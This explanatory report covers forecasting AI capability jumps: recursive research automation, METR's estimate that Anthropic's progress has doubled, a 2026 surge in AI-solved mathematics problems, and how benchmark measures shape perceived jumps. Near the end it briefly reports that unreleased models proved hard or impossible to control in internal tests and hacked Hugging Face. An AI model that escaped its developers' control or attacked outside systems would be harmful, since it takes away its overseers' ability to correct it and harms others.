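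| A simulator of part of the world | Driving | The accuracy of the simulator, then road trials |
| Public events | Forecasting | Waiting for the outcome |
| An expert or a customer | Graphic design, planning research | People's time and willingness to share data |
| A physical or social experiment | Testing drugs, running a new business | The experiment itself, and its costs and risks |

Developers can make the most progress in private in the first row, because they can run as many attempts as they can afford without showing any to outsiders. In the last row, a laboratory can prepare better candidates for a trial, but finding out whether a drug works in patients still takes months or years.

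A task can also move from one row to another. When someone builds a good enough simulator for work that previously required customers, a model that already has most of the necessary skills can suddenly get thousands of times more practice. This is probably the most likely way for this kind of feedback to cause a jump in a single ability. A forecaster could get some warning by watching for new simulators and automatic graders, and by checking whether their results match the judgments of people who do the work.

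Most jobs, including AI research, combine tasks from several rows, and the slowest necessary task limits the whole job. In AI research, a computer can check quickly whether a program runs, but testing a training method may require an expensive experiment, and it can take experienced researchers months to find out whether a question was worth asking.

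## When AI does the research

AI systems already do some of the tasks that make up AI research, and their share is growing. A better AI model can therefore help its developers build the next one. Most technologies lack this feedback loop; better penicillin, for example, did not help anyone find a more productive mold. Computer chips have a similar loop, since engineers have long used computers to design them. But if AI did all the research, the pace of research would depend on how good AI had already become.

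### One machine or many tasks

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the best-known version of this loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky later described a program that rewrites its own code and gets better at rewriting it each time. He thought such a program might far surpass people in weeks or hours.

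Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI technology can improve recursively without any single system improving itself. AI research and development consists of many tasks, such as preparing data, writing code and interpreting experiments, and developers can automate them one at a time with different specialized tools. Each tool speeds up work on the next generation of tools. Drexler thinks people could guide and monitor the work from outside this loop without slowing it down.

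He also argues that any method for making an AI improve itself would be useful for ordinary AI development first. By the time someone built a powerful self-improving agent, the world would probably already have very capable AI of other kinds. The argument is weaker if one developer finds the method and keeps it secret.

The two accounts imply different amounts of warning for forecasters. If Good is right, research may not speed up much until one machine becomes better than human designers. If Drexler is right, research starts to speed up when developers automate the first tasks, long before they automate the last. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, made a similar point when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May. It objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

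### The condition for acceleration

Even fully automated research might slow down, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares this slowdown with the speedup from automation, assuming that the number of computer chips stays the same and only the software improves.

Suppose one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough improvements to run two such systems on the same chips. The first doubling then takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them, and progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need six weeks, and progress is accelerating.

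More generally, let A be the quality of the software, measured by how much research it can do on the available chips, and let S be all the research done so far. Forethought assumes that

A = S^r

so r is the number of times the software doubles in quality when total research doubles. If AI does all the research, the amount done each month is proportional to A.

To double A, researchers must multiply S by 2^(1/r). Each doubling starts from a larger S than the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research. But the software is now twice as good, so research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

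2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer than the last, and when r is 1.2, each takes 11 percent less time. If the first doubling takes a month, the next few go like this:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
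| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 27 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 24 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 22 days | 8 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 19 days | 5 days |

With r at 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after about nine months. Real software would hit a limit first, because a given set of chips can do only so much. Nobody knows how far away that limit is, but r would fall toward zero as software approached it.

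Progress could also be very fast without accelerating. With r at 0.7, the software still becomes 32 times better in about 300 days. Forethought very roughly compares this to a year of current progress from better software, better chips and higher spending combined, though this progress would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

The one-month starting point is a guess. Forethought estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and expects many automated researchers to shorten that time. The chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years the number could be many millions. But the first systems able to match expert researchers might need thousands of seconds of computing to do what a person does in one second. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts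 until the software became more efficient.

### Estimates of r

Forethought estimates r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
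| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for the typical algorithm is the least reliable. Forethought divided the algorithm's 28 percent annual improvement by 7 percent, the approximate growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

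Forethought then raised its estimate of r for two reasons. Some improvements multiply one another, such as better training and faster ways of running the trained model, and this might double r. The data also mostly measure efficiency and leave out new abilities, and counting those might double r again. These adjustments gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers' computing power grew every year in the period the data cover, and the equation is for a fixed amount, so Forethought cut its guess to between 0.5 and 2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 29 percent less time.

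The cut may need to be larger, because these estimates have the same weakness as experience curves. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second, so anything else that improves software makes r look bigger. If growing computing power caused half the gains in image recognition, the true r would be 0.7 instead of 1.4, and progress would slow. The historical data make acceleration plausible, but they can't show that it is more likely than not.

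### What could slow the loop

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the available chips limit how many experiments they can run. Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Automated researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and spend more time on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions or tools for a model. They might also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

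That success was with a design OpenAI had already chosen. It's harder to predict from small tests which of many new designs will be best at full scale. The transformer's advantage over older designs, for example, grew as models got larger. If many important improvements are like the transformer in this way, researchers with a fixed number of chips would never find some of them.

Training a leading model can take months, however quickly researchers find improvements. Developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times more efficient, they can cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Forethought thinks long training runs would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. But shortening runs uses up some of the efficiency gains, so the loop would be weaker than the equation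 assumes.

Chip manufacture is a slower feedback loop than software. Forethought cites estimates that the cost of computing halved five to seven times with every doubling of total research spending on chips. But factories still have to make each new design, and some of the savings come only with production experience. AI companies will keep buying chips, so a calculation that assumes a fixed number of chips understates the likelihood of acceleration. Even so, factories could not keep up with software that doubled in quality every month.

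Judgment may be the hardest part of research to automate, since the models in Epoch AI's tests tended to prefer their own work to better work by people. If every copy of a model chooses the wrong question, running a million copies will waste a lot of computing. Some improvements also depend on data from deployment, which laboratory work can't supply.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If p is the share of the work that AI takes over and k is how many times faster AI does it, then

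speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

| Share of the work automated | AI is 10 times faster | AI is instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. If AI also does nine of those ten days' work instantly, one day remains and the limit rises to 100 times as fast. Automating the last few tasks therefore adds the most speed, so research could accelerate sharply toward the end even if AI took over tasks at a steady rate.

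The usual reply to this limit is that the remaining tasks can change. The 90 percent figure reflects how people organize research now, when programming and analysis take a lot of time. If both took almost no time, researchers might replace one long experiment with several short ones and much more analysis. If this halved the remaining work to five days, the limit would rise to 20. In Kokotajlo's simulation, growth took off even when many types of task could never improve, perhaps because some projects didn't need them. But some tasks have no substitute. A developer that has to train a large model to find out whether it works must still wait for the training to finish.

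### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI is speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of two and a half full-time people. They interviewed employees about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

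The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because earlier scores had understated Anthropic's progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

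METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how well it carried over to other work. Some specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

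METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So research seems to have sped up well before full automation, as one would expect from Drexler's account.

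Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that largely on trust.

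### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced its reasoning models, and nobody credited AI programming assistants with that because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic had no such change in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025.

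This explanation fits the public data well and agrees with METR's view that other factors contributed at first. METR thinks AI is the main reason progress is still so fast, but its evidence for that is redacted. The next year should help decide between the two explanations, because a one-time change of method would leave progress at its new speed, while growing automation should speed it up further.

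If AI did cause most of the doubling, it must have sped up researchers' own work by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better software and more computing power both contribute to AI progress, and only the software part has sped up. If they used to contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need experiments to find improvements. Cotra assumes that

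speed of software progress ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

so, with the same growth in computing power, labor has to become nine times as productive to triple the speed. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI, she gets a range of four to nine. She raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but the agreement between this figure and Cotra's equation is weaker evidence than it looks. In its May review, METR found an earlier survey of Anthropic employees unreliable because of its small sample and question framing, and its previous research had shown that people struggle to estimate such gains accurately. Cotra's equation is also a simple guess about how far labor can replace experiments.

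Progress sped up while training compute grew no faster than before, and METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) counts this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labor barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. But he finds it more plausible that a shortage of computing power would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but says "It could still go either way."

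### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's description of the version in force since July 2026, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from automation rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

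In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

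In early November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, either observation or expectation is enough. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement. But Anthropic knows more about its next models than anyone outside, and it expects AI to speed up its research further.

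### From acceleration to a jump

None of this implies a discontinuity. In Forethought's equation, software passes through every intermediate level even when r is 3, and Forethought says its analysis doesn't depend on sudden jumps in capability. Automating the last essential task could sharply speed up research, but AI would still improve from the level it had already reached.

For capability to jump, many years' worth of progress would have to arrive in a single step, with no system in between. This could happen if research became very fast while developers still had to wait for each new model. Suppose research now goes k times as fast as it used to, and a new model appears every T years. Each model then brings kT years of progress at the old rate, and T years have passed, so by AI Impacts' rule

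size of jump = (k − 1) × T

| Speed of research | New model every 3 months | New model every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times the old rate | 3 months | 1 year |
| 10 times | 2.25 years | 9 years |
| 41 times | 10 years | 40 years |

By METR's estimate, models that arrive every three months would each be only about three months ahead of the old trend. A ten-year jump at that interval would require research to go 41 times as fast as before. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 20 percent chance that a software explosion would fit more than ten years of progress into less than one. Even then, if the developer produced a new model every month, a year with ten years' progress would consist of twelve jumps of about nine months each. Improvements that don't require a new training run would make the steps smaller still.

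A single discovery could also cause a jump, and there is some evidence of modest ones. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep. Judging by Anthropic's public models alone, there could have been another jump, at its Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of the company's internal models rule this out because they show progress speeding up. But progress could have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user fitted the same scores quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

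Automating research has probably already helped speed up AI progress, but there is no sign yet that it produces jumps equal to many years of progress. We can't rule them out from past experience, because AI has not yet done all of the research. Automated researchers might find something as important as reasoning models every few months, which would look like rapid growth, or they might occasionally find something much bigger.

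How large a jump looks also depends on who is watching. A developer's staff might see a new internal model every month, while the public sees only what the company releases. If research sped up tenfold and a company released nothing for a year, its next model would look to outsiders as if it had arrived nine years ahead of the old trend.

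## Sudden results in AI and what they measure

A test score can jump even when the model has improved gradually. AI researchers first debated this at length over language models that seemed to gain new skills once they reached a certain size.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tests of multi-step reasoning, for example, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. The paper concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

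Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) traced many of these cases to all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right half the time. It gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. If it gets 70 percent of digits right, it scores about 3 percent, and at 90 percent it scores about 35 percent. A researcher who gave credit for each digit would see a steady rise from 50 to 70 to 90 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the finding as accuracy jumping while the probability that the model gives to the correct text improves smoothly and predictably.

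*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, accepts that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures, such as a model's error on a single example, and in its internal representations during one training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports such changes in very small models, so they don't require a large one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues against defining emergence by the shape of a graph, because that definition ignores the mechanisms inside the model and leaves out abilities that arise gradually.

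A sharp change during training differs from a gap between two finished models of different sizes. Developers who test a model often during training can watch the change happen, but customers see only the finished model. It is still unclear which changes in behavior reflect a new mechanism inside the model.

### A task of a hundred steps

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. Someone who orders a working program gets little from one that crashes at the last step. If a task has s steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance of finishing without a mistake is p^s.

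| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Average attempts per success on 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 38,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 1.1 |

Suppose each attempt at a 100-step job costs $10, a person would charge $1,000 for the job, and the customer can tell at once whether an attempt has worked. If the model is 90 percent reliable at each step, a finished job costs about $380,000 on average. At 99 percent, it costs about $27. The model's reliability at each step rose by only nine percentage points, but the customer now has good reason to use it. This jump in usefulness is real, as was the jump in transatlantic speed once aircraft had enough range to cross the ocean.

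How sudden this looks depends on how often the models are tested. If the error rate per step starts at 10 percent and halves every year, success on the 100-step task rises steeply but smoothly, from almost nothing to 0.6 percent after one year, then to 8, 28, 53 and 73 percent in the following years. But a researcher who tested only the first model and the one four years later would see a sudden rise from almost nothing to 53 percent. Even with yearly tests, the second year's gain would count as a jump of about 11 years under AI Impacts' rule if the earlier trend were treated as a straight line, but not if it were treated as exponential.

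The formula leaves out the chance to correct mistakes. A model that gets 90 percent of steps right and then catches and repairs nine-tenths of its errors is effectively 99 percent reliable per step. Better checking alone can therefore take a system from useless to useful on long tasks.

### Mathematics in 2026

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that people mocked language models a few years ago because they couldn't reliably multiply. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In Epoch AI's early 2026 conversation *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt still gave olympiad gold and a few open problems as a good baseline for what AI could do.

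The surge began a few months later:

| Date in 2026 | Result | AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 20 | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about points in a plane | An OpenAI model |
| July 19 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Claude Fable 5 |
| August 1 | New results on ten long-standing problems | An internal version of GPT-6 Astra |
| October 6 | Papers on 372 open problems | An unreleased OpenAI model |
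| November 20 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | Internal Claude models |

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports two more disproofs from late July, one of a 30-year-old conjecture and the other of a 153-year-old one.

To measure the surge, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and took the top 100. AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, resolved 32 of them in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

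An older estimate of the normal pace is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that about half of any group were resolved within a century. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about one problem in 300 every six months, and 32 of 100 in about 56 years. The Wikipedia list has its own biases, but no plausible correction for them would reduce 56 years to six months.

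On this measure, the rate of progress rose abruptly to nearly 70 times the average since 1992. Whether there was also a discontinuity depends on what counts as one step. Each solved problem equalled only about a year of earlier progress, but OpenAI published hundreds of results on one day.

The problems do not seem to have had unusually easy answers. Several of the summer's results were counterexamples, which can be quick to check and may take no deep theory. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of what people had achieved in the previous decade. The share was similar in the October papers, where Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among the 372. According to OpenAI, 63 percent of the problems were fully solved and another 27 percent were solved in special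 cases.

Until August 2026, most of AI's successes in mathematics were on problems posed by one mathematician, Paul Erdős, so Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) asked that month what made his problems so suited to AI. By October, the results covered most broad areas of mathematics.

At least some of the work seems to recombine existing parts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a technique that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. He had used it in a few unexpected places, and he found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A model trained on most of mathematics can try far more such techniques on each problem than a person, who may have only a few available.

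### Why the results came so quickly

The simplest explanation for a sudden result is that a gradually improving skill passed a threshold. A list of famous open problems contains only those that people have tried and failed to solve. AI could therefore improve for years, almost to the level of the best mathematicians, and still solve none of them. With a little more improvement, it could start solving the problems just beyond human reach in every field at once.

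GPT-6 Astra's scores fit this explanation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult problems whose answers mathematicians already know. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 problems that nobody had solved, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent), and the other models solved none. So a model that solves nearly all the problems on a test within the human limit can still solve very few beyond it.

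Broader measures of released models show no break either. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that three leading models from the months of the surge scored 162, 164 and 166 on Epoch AI's general index. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems with short but unpublished solutions, found in October that two systems had solved nine and seven problems out of ten, each two more than in the previous round. That doesn't look like a sudden leap, and a gain of two could easily be luck, since each round used ten different problems.

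More effort and computing power could also explain these results. Some were expensive. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on one search for weaknesses in cryptography. But OpenAI gave a figure of roughly $2,000 for the computing behind its ten August results. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes this as the total, while Willison reads it as the cost of each result. For the October papers, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result, and Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this much computing costs between $100 and $1,000. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

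Counting only the successes understates the effort, because OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get results on 372, or nearly eleven attempts per result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost between about $1,000 and $11,000, and the whole exercise would have cost at most a few million dollars. That total excludes exceptions such as a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which didn't come from the standard procedure.

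The main change was that people could try many more problems. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, the mathematician Dave Anderson (2026) describes pasting a problem into a public model, adding a few words of encouragement and waiting an hour or two. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems for people to try with AI agents. More attempts could explain a great many solutions to problems that few people had ever worked on. They are a poor explanation for the 32 on djbinder's list, which were included because mathematicians wrote about them so often. The FrontierMath Erdős test also counts against this explanation, since all five models had the same budget and only the newest solved anything, though two problems are a small sample.

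A new method is harder to rule out, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how it trained its strongest models. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description too broad to exclude a new method. But both companies produced major results within a few months of each other. If a single secret discovery were responsible, both would have had to obtain it at about the same time, so it seems more likely that they were following similar paths.

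Machine-checked proofs probably helped in two ways. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step of a proof, so developers get automatic feedback, as they do in chess. A checker also makes an unreliable model useful. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent, 22 attempts give it a 90 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker can identify. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read all 22. But Lean is more than ten years old, so it can't explain why the surge happened when it did. And only 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so the model could evidently find many solutions without one.

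The threshold best explains when the surge began, but it doesn't explain how far the surge went. In May AI disproved a conjecture about distances between points. By November it had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years and which was surely more than slightly beyond their reach. AI's underlying skill must also have been rising fast, as one would expect if AI was already speeding up its developers' research.

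Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a visible precursor. The hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on the center line of a strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges. The long paper in OpenAI's release excluded them from a quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side. The full proof came from a different company, and anyone following the subject had only about six weeks' warning.

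The number of solved problems will probably grow more slowly even if AI keeps improving. Tao (2026) compares good open problems to a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent endless new questions, such as the value of some remote digit of pi, but few of the answers would teach mathematicians anything. Of the 100 problems on djbinder's list, 68 remain unsolved, and they are presumably harder on average than the 32 that have been solved.

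The surge has also changed little outside mathematics so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some once people understand the ideas. In November, as Hong reported, no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

### What outsiders could see

Most people who read about these results couldn't use the models behind them. OpenAI published its August results about a month before it began to release GPT-6 Astra. The model behind the October papers was still unreleased on November 24, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on debates inside both companies. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff had found the unreleased models difficult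 or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

If the companies keep their best models for internal use, public test scores could level off while the frontier inside the companies continues to rise, and forecasters might mistake this for a plateau. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even further behind. In First Proof's October test, the one open-weight system made major errors on all ten problems, and reviewers judged it generally weaker than the best model of December 2025. People who worked at OpenAI, people who subscribed to its products and people who used only free models could therefore have held very different views of what AI could do in mathematics at the time.

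Mathematics is unusual because a company can publish a proof without releasing the model that found it. Many other abilities leave nothing that outsiders can inspect. The public may learn of them only when something goes wrong, as when unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. The public would then get safer models, but its knowledge of what the most advanced models can do would be more out of date.

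### Humanity's First Exam

Two testers with full access to a model can still disagree about when it gained an ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model tried each question six times. From these attempts, Kelly and colleagues calculated how each model would do on 16 attempts at a family, four for each variant.

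| Model | At least one of 16 right | Right on a single attempt | All 16 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |

Whether a forecast of when AI would score 90 percent was right depends on how success is counted. If one success in 16 attempts is enough, all 18 models reach 90 percent, including a small, cheap one from July. With a single attempt, 12 do. If all 16 attempts must succeed, only GPT-6.2 Astra does. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score on the first measure didn't change, while the score on the strictest rose by 24 points. Progress would seem to have finished if judged by the first measure, but would still seem very fast if judged by the strictest.

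Which measure of AI performance matters depends on how the work is checked. When a proof checker can verify each attempt, one success in many is enough, which is partly why AI could transform mathematics before it was reliable. An agent that fills in forms or sends payments unsupervised has to be right nearly every time.

These results also show that multiplying success rates across many steps can overstate the risk of failure. If all 16 attempts had been independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would have got through about 70 percent of the families, and Claude Opus 5.5, at 91.2 percent per attempt, about 23 percent. The actual figures were 92.4 and 63 percent. A model's mistakes tend to fall on the same questions, and about half of the average shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Repeating a question that a model can answer therefore adds less risk than the multiplication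 implies, but retrying one that it can't answer also helps less.

More computing can raise consistency without a new model. With more reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon raised the share of families on which all 16 attempts succeeded from 63.1 to 80.5 percent. Nearly all of the gain was in text and symbols. The score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on questions about images. About three-quarters of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, so vision is the main limit on this test. A better vision system could therefore produce a sudden rise in consistency that years of better reasoning would not.

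People also make mistakes on these questions. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer the original question in each family without a calculator or other tools. They kept the 136 questions that at least three people got right, and all four were right on only 86 of those. This compares different people rather than the same person on different days, so it doesn't measure human consistency directly. But it suggests that requiring 16 correct answers in a row is stricter than the standard most employers apply to their staff, and that AI may become useful for some unsupervised work before it can meet that requirement.

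## Making a forecast with the model

AI may already be reliable by one measure and years away from being reliable by another, so a forecaster has to choose a measure before predicting a date. The remaining steps follow from how research, development and application affect one another.

1. Choose the measure and the observer. Write down a number, a date and whose view counts, since a developer's staff may use a model long before the public does. If the question is about a jump, state its size.
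2. List the missing parts. The list shows whether the target is implementable, near-term achievable or only longer-term conceivable, in which case a date would be a guess. Allow for problems that will show up only when engineers put the parts together.
3. Find the slowest necessary feedback loop. Ask who or what can tell whether an attempt worked, and how long that takes. A proof checker needs seconds and a drug trial needs years.
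4. Look for thresholds. If one property has to reach a certain level before another counts, track them separately, as someone could have tracked the speed and range of aircraft before 1919.
5. Check whether money and attention have already arrived. A rich newcomer can cause a jump in a small field much more easily than in a crowded one.
6. Start from a base rate or a measured trend, and adjust it for the answers to the other questions. Write each adjustment as a number, so that someone who disagrees can change it.

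Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. Researchers have, however, gone back to old forecasts to find out which kinds came true.

### How past forecasts have fared

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a machine that could do well on IQ tests but nothing else would count, a problem raised in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident.

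In 2012, Carie Mullins led one of the largest studies of forecast accuracy for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the team collected 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than medium- and long-term ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion.

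*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a journal article from the same research program, found that only two of nine attributes, the method and the time horizon, significantly affected accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. This suggests asking experts about missing parts and thresholds, but taking the date from a trend where there is one.

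Open Philanthropy, which funds research, then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and checked 435 of them. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy and other subjects. A forecast counted as a success if the actual wait for the event was within 30 percent of the predicted wait. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

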